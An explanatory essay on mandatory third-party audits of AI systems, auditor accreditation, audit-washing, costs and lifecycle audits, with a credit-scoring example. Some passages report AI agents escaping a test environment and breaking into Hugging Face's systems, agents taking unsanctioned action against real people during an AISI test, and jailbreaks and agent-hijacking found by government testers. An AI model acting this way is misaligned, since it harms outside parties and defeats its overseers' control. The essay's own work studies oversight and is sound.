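# Mandatory third-party audits of AI systems and the accreditation of their auditors

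## What is a third-party audit of an AI system, and who vouches for the auditor?

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside body gathers evidence about the system or the company behind it, compares that evidence with criteria fixed beforehand, and reports the result. Other industries have long relied on the practice. Accountants audit company accounts, laboratories test consumer goods, and inspectors visit food plants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these. Academic work on the subject is recent. *Auditing large language models* (2023) traces it to a 2014 article on auditing algorithms. Governments have since begun to require some audits of AI, so it now matters in practice what counts as an audit and who may carry one out.

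### First, second and third parties

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, uses the term "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. It classifies those who carry out the assessment by their stake in the outcome. A first party provides the thing being assessed or is itself being assessed. A second party has a user's interest in it, like a bank that checks a credit-scoring model before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing being assessed.

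Whether an audit is first-party or third-party depends on who controls it. If a company hires a consultant to run its internal audit on its behalf and under its direction, the audit is still first-party. The definition does not depend on who pays, so a certifier that charges the company a fee can still be a third party. This arrangement troubles many critics of auditing.

Writers on AI do not all follow this usage. Suppose a developer hires a large accounting firm to test its chatbot. Under the ISO/IEC definition, this is a third-party audit, provided the developer does not control the firm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the firm an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call the same job a second-party audit. The classification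 of regulators also varies. The ISO/IEC glossary lists consumer-protection regulators among those with a user's interest, which makes them second parties. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), however, gives the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit.

Raji and colleagues conclude from this confusion that people should judge an audit scheme by its arrangements, not its label. These arrangements include who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, and who decides whether to publish the findings. A company that promises only a "third-party audit" has not specified any of them.

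### Audit, evaluation, verification, inspection, certification

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, asking a model a thousand chemistry questions and counting the right answers is an evaluation, even without a pass mark. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. An assessment consists of evaluation, verification or both.

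An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier AI developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than about a year behind the best, to do both, with deep access to non-public information. They argue that a company might claim only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system", and an auditor could verify this without anyone learning more about the system's safety.

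Sources disagree about how much an audit should depend on criteria. The ISO/IEC definition requires that they exist before the audit starts. *Auditing large language models* separates compliance audits, which compare a system with set rules, from risk audits, which are open-ended inquiries into how it works and what could go wrong. It argues that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, because the standards were still missing and the models have so many uses. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by contrast, argues that an effective external audit has to reach a determined outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act. Each seems right on its own point, since open-ended inquiry can find faults that no criterion covers, but a buyer or regulator can do little with a list of concerns and no verdict.

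Inspection is closely related to auditing. In the ISO/IEC glossary, an inspector examines an object and determines whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. Testing is narrower than both and determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure.

Certification comes after these steps. Someone reviews the evidence and, if it shows that the requirements are met, issues a statement saying so. The statement is called a certification if a third party issues it and a declaration if the maker does. An audit can therefore end without a certificate. A certificate covers only its stated scope, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. According to the glossary, it carries no legal guarantee of its own.

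A company can easily abuse the scope of an audit, whether or not it holds a certificate. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal challenges to how the company had obtained its pictures of faces.

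### Model, product and organisation

An "AI audit" can examine a model, a product that runs on it, or the model's developer, and *Auditing large language models* proposes a separate audit for each. A model audit takes place after initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular purpose. It covers properties such as performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract the training data. An application audit checks whether a product that runs on the model complies with the law and what effects it has over time. A governance audit covers the developer's quality management, its records of how it built the model, and who within the organization is responsible for what. The appropriate time for each check also varies, from design to retirement.

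New York City requires independent audits of AI that informs employment decisions. Suppose one such tool ranks job applicants using a language model from another company. An auditor can test the tool in its actual setting and see, for example, whether it ranks comparable men and women alike. But testing the tool will not show how the model's developer sourced its training data, or whether the developer has sound procedures for catching faults. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if that model has also been audited.

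A frontier model, by contrast, has no single purpose to test it against. An auditor can test whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but that test doesn't cover whether the company protects the model from thieves, how it uses the model internally before release, or whether managers listen when safety staff object. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole risk from one part of it, and they want auditors to examine the entire organisation.

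*Auditing large language models* argues for auditing models as well as the products built on them, even though harm happens in use and a model is hard to assess apart from any context. Some faults, such as those in the training data, are best dealt with upstream, before thousands of products inherit them. The paper limits its governance audits to the model's developer, because auditing the internal processes of every small firm that builds on a model would be very difficult.

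### The chain of trust

Suppose a British company shows a customer its certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI. The customer may never have heard of the auditor that issued it. Whether the customer should trust the certificate depends on a chain of four links: a standard, an auditor, an accreditation body and a government.

An audit starts with a standard. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) describes standards as documents setting out established practice, which experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. They are usually voluntary, though a law can make them binding or, as with Europe's harmonised standards, attach legal benefits to following them. The institute warns that without clear objectives behind the standard, assessors will not know what to look for and buyers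 will be unable to compare certificates. Investors have seen this happen with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where, according to Raji and colleagues, vague criteria risk turning certificates into "cheap talk". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that technical standards for AI were still in development, which left it unclear what to expect of AI systems or of the firms that check them.

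Next, an auditor checks the company against the standard. Without this step, outsiders have only the company's own declaration, and they cannot tell whether it is careful or just convenient. The declaration may be honest, but the people deciding whether a system is safe enough work for a business that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can put pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

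An accreditation body checks the auditor. The ISO/IEC glossary defines accreditation as a third party's formal statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in particular kinds of assessment. It applies to certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies, not to the AI product. Britain's accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It judges those certifiers against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

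Where no one vouches for auditors, anyone can set up as one. The British market in 2025 came close to that. The UK government counted more than 520 companies selling AI assurance, which broadly means checking and vouching for AI. It found the existing certificates of competence hard to judge, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also cited an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A bad auditor can be worse than none, because its certificate makes a check that did not work look credible.

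At the top, a government recognises the accreditation body. EU law, as published in the union's legal database EUR-Lex (2021), defines a national accreditation body as the only one in its country whose authority to accredit comes from the state. European Accreditation, the association of these bodies, adds that they work as a public authority and not for profit. The ISO/IEC glossary also allows for accreditation bodies whose authority rests on contracts or market acceptance instead. Several such bodies could then compete, and an auditor that failed with a strict one could apply to a lax one, so the customer would again not know whom to believe.

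Because no authority sits above governments to check accreditation bodies, these bodies examine one another against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, so that a certificate from one country is recognised in others. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run this system with a sister organisation for laboratories. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), a single new body replaced both on 1 January 2026.

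Even when the certifier is properly accredited, a certificate covers only what the standard behind it requires. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, so an accredited certifier could properly certify a company whose hiring tool discriminates, as long as the company's management system met the standard's requirements.

### Compulsory audits and accredited auditors

A law can require a company to undergo an audit without requiring the auditor to be accredited, though people who argue about AI audits often treat the two requirements as one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, notes that the auditors must be independent of the company and free of conflicts of interest. Neither the act nor New York's law on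 hiring tools requires auditors to be accredited.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the reverse case. No general law requires a company to get the certificate, but a company can choose an accredited certifier. Parts of European product law require both an audit and an accredited auditor. Neither was required for most outside testing of frontier models when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in January 2026. Developers who gave outsiders non-public access typically did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing and scope of the testing and which findings were published.

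Compulsory audits and auditor credentials raise separate concerns. The software company Databricks told the NTIA that the supply of AI auditors was not yet mature enough to support compulsory audits, which is an objection to compulsion, or at least to its timing. The NTIA worried that credentials could shrink the supply of auditors further if they were too strict or too few bodies issued them. It suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals might be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials.

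The two reforms need not arrive together either. The British government decided in 2025 that the market was not ready to get the full benefit of accreditation. It chose instead to work towards a profession for individual auditors, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and left certification or registration for later. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, and look to insurance and public procurement to help encourage companies to take part. A legislature that wanted both reforms at once would first need a standard that accreditation bodies could judge auditors by. If a law required accredited auditors before that standard existed, companies would have nobody they could lawfully hire.

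## Why require audits by law instead of leaving them to companies?

AI companies can hire outside auditors voluntarily, so supporters of mandatory audits have to explain why that is not enough. They usually argue that outsiders cannot check a developer's safety claims from public information, and that the developer's own assessment is unreliable because a favourable one helps it sell its product. Publishing more would not solve the problem, they argue, because much of the evidence should stay confidential. They add that companies that skip voluntary audits save money and lose little, and that outside examiners find faults that would otherwise stay hidden. If these claims are true, someone independent has to see the confidential evidence, and only a law can make every company give them access.

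Each of these claims has its critics, and each holds better for some kinds of AI than for others.

### What outsiders can check on their own

Developers of frontier models publish system cards, reports on how they tested a model and what they found. According to Brundage and colleagues, such public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some cards do not name the outside testers. In 2025, scholars advising California's governor similarly found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development (quoted in Swift, 2025, *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*).

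Critics can answer that outsiders find plenty of faults without special access. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions academics in Italy who used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions. But attacks like this can only prove that a model has a fault, not that it is safe, even if a hundred of them fail.

How much an outsider can learn also depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much access the networks had to a model's internals, how many queries they could make and how much computing power they had. More queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating whether a simple classifier treats two groups differently. Internal access was decisive, however, for catching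 a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The experiments on both tasks used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large commercial systems. They suggest that an outsider who can query a hiring tool freely could check it for bias fairly well, as long as the company is honest.

Companies do not always cooperate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which platforms delayed or never provided data they had promised or were legally required to provide. During a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm under study changed without notice.

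### Developers as judges of their own work

Companies face commercial pressure to release their models, but Brundage and colleagues also see a danger in self-assessment even when everyone is honest, because close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts and explain warnings away. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

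Industry groups reply that a company knows its system best and can assess the risks itself. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports that OpenAI told the agency voluntary commitments should suffice on some issues, including testing before release. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, wants the law to require companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. This work is useful and gives an auditor something to examine. But the company is still judging its own system, and it doesn't bear most of the harm if it judges wrongly. For example, the maker of a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants loses nothing until somebody notices.

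An outside auditor also has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays it. Companies' own conflicts of interest are therefore a reason to require audits by law only if the law also protects the auditor's independence.

### Why publication is not enough

Requiring developers to publish more, instead of requiring audits, could expose evidence that would help attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the system card for a model released in 2026, summarises the company's internal report on safeguards but leaves out details that attackers could use. It also omits the company's scenarios for new kinds of biological threat, which OpenAI showed to selected outsiders. Other evidence consists of trade secrets or personal data. An auditor can read such material in confidence and publish a conclusion, which informs the public while revealing less to attackers than full disclosure would.

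The company usually decides what is confidential, so it can also hide embarrassing facts by calling them confidential. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions, which the two sides had agreed on beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because it defines reportable incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

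METR, the non-profit evaluator that carried out the investigation, has since called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies.

If outsiders must negotiate with a company for access, the company can set the questions and edit the answers. A statute could settle in advance who sets the questions and who may edit the answers. This seems a better reason for legislation than the mere secrecy of some information.

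### Companies that skip the audit

A careful developer pays for an audit and may lose weeks to it, while a less careful rival can make the same safety claims without one. Buyers cannot easily tell the two apart. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts responsible companies at a disadvantage and leaves the public exposed to the worst ones. The firm Protofect told the NTIA that companies have few reasons to commission outside audits unless the law or their clients demand them.

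Customers sometimes demand audits even when no law requires them. Companies choose to pay Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, to certify their consumer products because shoppers may avoid goods without a trusted mark. Brundage and colleagues expect audited AI developers to gain a similar advantage with governments and regulated industries, and to get better terms from insurers. If they are right, audits could spread without a general mandate.

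Customer demand for audits works best when the buyer bears the risk. A bank will pay for assurance that a model does not leak the bank's data, but it has much less reason to pay for assurance that a stranger cannot use the same model to attack a hospital. Job applicants have no say in which screening tool an employer buys. When the harm falls on people outside the sale, customer demand is likely to produce too few audits.

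Careful companies may even welcome a legal requirement to be audited. Leaders of the American aviation industry pushed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. One company's failures can also hurt others. Brundage and colleagues note that after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread across companies and lasted for years.

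Britain has so far kept its testing of frontier models voluntary. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary approach in August 2026 but declined to rule out legislation.

### What outside testers have found

The best evidence that outsiders find hidden faults comes from government testing of frontier models. Those tests covered particular safeguards and were much narrower than an audit of a whole company.

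OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such collaborations. In May 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began to test the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both due out that summer. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, tightening enforcement and retraining some of the filters.

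The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its staff first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because the product was already on the market, this case supports testing after release as well as before. Anthropic has also reported vulnerabilities that the two agencies found, according to MLex (2025).

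The results for GPT-5.6 in 2026 were more mixed. Four private organisations tested its safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. The AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. It found some in every round of testing for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes safeguards as improving, but AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it examined.

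The developers might not have found these faults on their own. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so AISI seems to have found faults that a large internal effort missed. But AISI had help that a criminal would lack, and some of the faults might have gone unexploited for a long time. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the companies and agencies involved, which have an interest in showing that their work together is useful. Even so, the evidence is hard to dismiss, because outsiders reported specific faults that were then fixed.

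All of this evidence came from voluntary arrangements, though, so it supports outside testing more directly than it supports compulsion. One case suggests what a law could add. *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but the version it sent to AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Attacks from other outside testers failed against the final version, which is some reassurance. A legal duty could have made release depend on a successful retest.

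### Is it too early?

Many opponents accept that outside scrutiny has value but object to the timing. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813, a California bill under which the state would designate independent AI auditors. It argued that the state was approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what the audit should examine. The bill required auditors to have suitable expertise, but not a minimum level of experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The state's approval would still have given them credibility with customers and courts.

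SB 813 leaves audits voluntary, but the alliance doubted that they would remain voluntary in practice. The bill makes an audit done to an identified standard relevant in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, so companies might buy audits simply to protect themselves. Deb (2026), writing for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor that supports the bill, views the same design more favorably. The state would set goals such as safety and privacy, and qualified experts would verify whether AI systems met them.

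Opponents had made a similar case against an earlier bill, AB 1405, which set rules for auditors who carry out audits required by other state laws but did not itself order any company to undergo one. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA, an industry group, said the bill would impose compulsory audits before there were comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight. That overstated the bill's effect. They also complained, more fairly, that it demanded too little of auditors.

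The lack of standards is a serious problem if an audit must end in a pass or a fail, but much less of one if the auditor's job is to look for faults. AISI, for example, broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards without an international standard. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the choice of when to legislate as an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It recommends starting with laws that generate evidence, by making companies disclose how they manage risks and letting public bodies verify the disclosures.

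### Audit-washing

Scholars use the term "audit-washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes how powerful interests can use audit-washing to look accountable when they are not.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows how a poor standard makes this possible. The paper studies software that American forensic laboratories use to judge how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Laboratories must test the software before using it in real cases, and a standard called ASB 018 sets out how. The paper examines five reports of these tests, from laboratories of different sizes. All five could pass as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

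For example, under ASB 018 a laboratory is meant to find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They could do this because the standard only requires them to "address" or "consider" various matters, which takes little or no testing. At least one US court has nevertheless treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the software's results as evidence.

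These laboratories were testing software that they wanted to use themselves, so the study cannot separate the effect of a vague standard from the effect of an auditor with a stake in the result. An independent auditor might have been stricter, but could also have signed off on the same reports under the same standard.

Requiring audits by law may make audit-washing worse, because every company then needs to pass and the law backs the certificate. Voluntary audits are also open to audit-washing, since the company can choose a narrow scope and a friendly auditor, so the risk is mainly a reason to be careful about what the law requires. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what and the minimum work required, and that people other than the standards' intended users help write them.

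### Government testing, liability and insurance

Brundage and colleagues argue against relying mainly on governments to examine AI systems, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with the industry. They also do not want one institution to hold too much power over AI. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. But AISI's results suggest that a well-funded government agency can overcome the shortage of expertise, and its staff do not depend on the companies they examine for their pay.

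Few countries have spent as much on public AI testing as Britain. News Times puts the British government's backing for the AI Security Institute (AISI) at £360 million, while the American counterpart was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure is not an annual budget, which narrows the gap, but the gap is still large. Public testers can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. A public agency also could not easily examine every hiring and credit tool on the market.

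Liability would let companies choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. One advantage is that a company would pay nothing if its product were harmless. But a victim has to know that an AI system caused the harm and prove that the company was careless, often with evidence that only the company holds. No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues point out that courts have no settled standard of care for frontier AI, and suggest that audit records could help show whether a company took reasonable care. Liability would therefore work better alongside audits than as a replacement for them.

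Insurers could demand audits without any law, since they must pay for accidents and so have a good reason to check their customers. But some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new and hard to estimate. Audits could supply the data they lack. Even then, insurers would care only about the losses they cover, which don't include harms that nobody can successfully sue over.

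### What audits cost

Published estimates of the cost of an audit are rough. The US Chamber of Commerce told the NTIA that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group replied that the cost was modest compared with that of developing a system. Both can be right, because the same fee is a much larger share of a small company's revenue. An annual audit costing $300,000 would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up with $3 million a year, but 0.06% for a developer with $500 million.

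The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, for the Hugging Face investigation. Most of the work was using an OpenAI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents and the more than 70,000 messages they had exchanged. That sum leaves out the researchers' time and covers a single incident, so a full audit of a frontier developer could well cost more. The cost would also rise with the degree of confidence required, since auditors who take less on trust have more to check.

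Running a scheme costs public money as well. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee. The money would have paid for a public register of AI auditors, staff to run it and a system for handling complaints, but not for any audits. The bill let the agency charge auditors a fee to cover reasonable administrative costs. If 100 auditors had enrolled and split the whole cost equally, each would have paid $50,000 to $100,000 a year, enough to keep small firms out of the market.

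The NTIA accepted that mandatory audits would burden smaller businesses, but thought the costs manageable and listed several ways to reduce them. Auditors could ask specific questions instead of receiving all the underlying data, and could build on checks that companies already make. A shared body could develop standards once for everyone, and governments or trade associations could help small firms comply.

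### Which systems should the law cover?

The case for requiring audits by law is strongest for frontier models, because much of the important evidence is confidential, a failure could hurt people who never bought the product, and the few companies involved can afford audits. Outside testers have already found serious weaknesses in these models. These reasons are enough to justify a law that requires the companies to admit independent examiners, give them adequate access, and let them retest important fixes before release, and that bars the companies from vetoing their conclusions. They do not yet justify requiring every developer to obtain a certificate, because certification without a sound standard encourages audit-washing.

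The argument supports compulsory audits for high-risk products, such as hiring and credit tools, where lawmakers can say what the auditor must measure. The people assessed with these tools usually can't inspect them or choose another, so customer demand will not protect those people. Many of the makers are small, and an outsider can sometimes test for bias without seeing inside the model, so a narrow, well-defined test that a small company can afford is a better start than a broad certificate of good conduct.

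Low-risk software does not need a compulsory audit. If a program that sorts holiday photographs works badly, its users can see the mistakes and switch to another, and an audit could easily cost more than the harm it prevents.

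## What would be audited at each stage of a system's life?

The timing of an audit limits what an auditor can find, because each stage offers evidence that is hard to get at any other. Just before release, an auditor can test the finished system, but the developer may have already thrown away the original data and the failed versions. After release, the auditor can see how people use the system, which earlier tests can only approximate.

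Auditing by stages began as a proposal for companies to audit themselves. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed that a company's own auditors gather documents throughout development and test the system before launch. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander and colleagues proposed layered auditing, which divides audits by what they examine. Separate audits cover the developer, the model and the product, and each uses the others' findings.

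Later work applies the stages to outside auditors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) covers the stages from deciding whether to use AI at all through monitoring. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes national audit offices' checklist of the documents an auditor needs at each stage. The table below divides a system's life into nine stages. The stopping points in its last column are proposals, not existing rules.

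| Stage | What can go wrong | Evidence best gathered then | What the auditor tests | Finding that should stop or delay the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | AI makes a decision worse than the old method did | Forecasts from before anyone knows the results | Expected benefit, and who could be harmed | Nobody can say what would count as failure |
| Data | Data are unlawful, mislabelled or unrepresentative | Original data, before cleaning | Samples traced to their source; gaps for particular groups | The company cannot show where important data came from |
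| Training | Developers make unrecorded changes; the model gains dangerous abilities | Intermediate versions, change logs, failed runs | Whether the logs explain the final model | Unexplained training runs, or abilities that outstrip security |
| Testing before release | Tests are too easy or too narrow | Full results, including unflattering ones | A sample of the company's tests, plus new ones | A serious fault remains, or a fix has not passed a retest |
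| Use inside the company | Staff give the system wide permissions too early | Internal logs, near misses, staff concerns | Whether actual permissions match company policy | Nobody records what the system does or can shut it off |
| Public release | The released version differs from the tested one | Final settings and approvals | Whether the two versions match | They do not match |
| Monitoring in use | Users, data or attackers change | Real outcomes, complaints, incidents | Whether the monitoring catches known faults | Harm passes an agreed limit, so the company must restrict or withdraw the system |
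| Modification | An update undoes an earlier finding | Old and new versions side by side | Every test the change could affect | The company has not tested the affected parts |
| Retirement | Copies stay in use, or records disappear | List of users and copies | Whether access ends and necessary records survive | People could no longer challenge past decisions |

### A credit-scoring system, from plan to approval

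Suppose a vendor builds a system to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default. A lender plans to use it for salaried applicants in one country and to refuse anyone whose estimate is above 10%. The EU's 2024 AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but leaves the assessment to the vendor, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. In this example, the vendor hires an outside auditor anyway.

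At the design stage, the auditor checks whether the system is likely to do better than the lender's existing method. If not, the lender has no reason to accept the new risks.

As is common in lending, the data show whether the people the lender approved repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. The auditor checks how the vendor dealt with this gap and what "default" means in the data, since one missed payment is very different from six.

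During training, the auditor needs a record of the vendor's attempts to build the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists suitable records, including bias tests on intermediate models and the code's version history. The paper addresses much larger developers, but the same records would show if the credit vendor had trained forty versions and kept the one that happened to pass its bias test.

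Before release, the auditor tests the finished system on past borrowers whom the vendor had left out of the training data. Among 1,000 people with an estimated default risk of 5%, about 50 should have defaulted. The auditor then takes 10,000 borrowers who repaid and finds that the system would have refused 540 of the 9,000 aged 25 or over and 60 of the 1,000 under 25, which is 6% of each group.

Next, the lender's staff try the system on real applications while still making the decisions themselves, and the auditor checks whether they notice its mistakes. At release, the auditor confirms that the lender is using the tested version with the same 10% limit. The auditor then approves only that version, with that limit, for salaried applicants in that country.

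### What lapses when the system changes

A year later, the vendor retrains the system on the latest twelve months of loans. The auditor repeats the test on the 10,000 borrowers who repaid, and the system would again refuse 600 of them. This time, it would refuse 450 of the older borrowers (5%) and 150 of the younger ones (15%), so it now refuses young people much more often than before. The new data also come only from applicants whom the old version approved, so its mistakes can carry over into the new one.

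The lender then starts to use the system for self-employed applicants in a neighbouring country. Nobody changes the software, but an estimated risk of 5% may no longer mean that 50 in 1,000 will default. The lender will approve people who cannot repay if the true figure is 120, and refuse many who could repay if it is 20. The auditor needs local data to find out the true figure.

| Conclusion of the first audit | After retraining | After the move |
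|---|---|---|
| The system is better than the lender's old method | Needs a quick check | Lapses, because the comparison was for other applicants |
| The data are lawful and representative | Lapses for the new data | The finding on lawfulness stands; the finding on representativeness lapses |
| Estimated risks match actual defaults | Lapses | Lapses |
| The system treats groups alike | Lapses | Lapses, and other groups may now matter |
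| Staff can spot and correct mistakes | Stands if staff can still explain the results | Lapses if new staff or new kinds of evidence are involved |
| The system is secure | Stands, except for any new data connection | Stands if the lender uses the same computers |
| The vendor manages changes well | Stands if the vendor followed its own procedure | Says little about the lender, which made this change |

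Between these changes, the lender has to watch for earlier signs as well as defaults, because a borrower may take months to miss enough payments to default. These signs include a different mix of applicants, a rising refusal rate in one group or more complaints.

When the lender eventually replaces the system, it should keep the records it needs to explain past refusals, delete personal data it no longer needs, and make sure no other department still uses the old scores. Retirement is easy to neglect. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores countries on this stage and gives the top mark only to policies that cover data retention, model updates and the system's withdrawal.

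### When is a modification "substantial"?

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the act's definition of the term, which covers changes made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as possible examples. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider set out and assessed beforehand do not count.

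The vendor's yearly retraining would probably not need a new assessment if the vendor had described it in the original documents and the results stayed within the limits given there. Whether the move to self-employed applicants needs one depends more on wording, because a system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use given in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The move changes the purpose if the vendor mentioned only salaried applicants in one country in these materials, but the vendor can argue that it does not if the wording was "consumer lending in Europe".

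CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition spares them later assessments. An auditor should accept a broad definition only if the provider has tested the system across the whole range, not just described it. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical AI. Its framework, according to Ferrario and Hatherley's *Update Opacity* (2026), combines a list of permitted changes with a method for making them safely.

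If the lender makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. It would then need information that only the vendor has. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, requires the vendor, as the original provider, to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failings and give access for testing. The high-risk duties apply to credit and hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

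This definition is hard to apply to frequent updates because small changes add up. If each of ten updates widens the gap between two groups' refusal rates by half a percentage point, each looks minor, but together they widen it by five points. An auditor should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the last full audit, not just with the version before it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Commission had not said whether a provider "foresees" a drift when it knows the drift's limits but not its path. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

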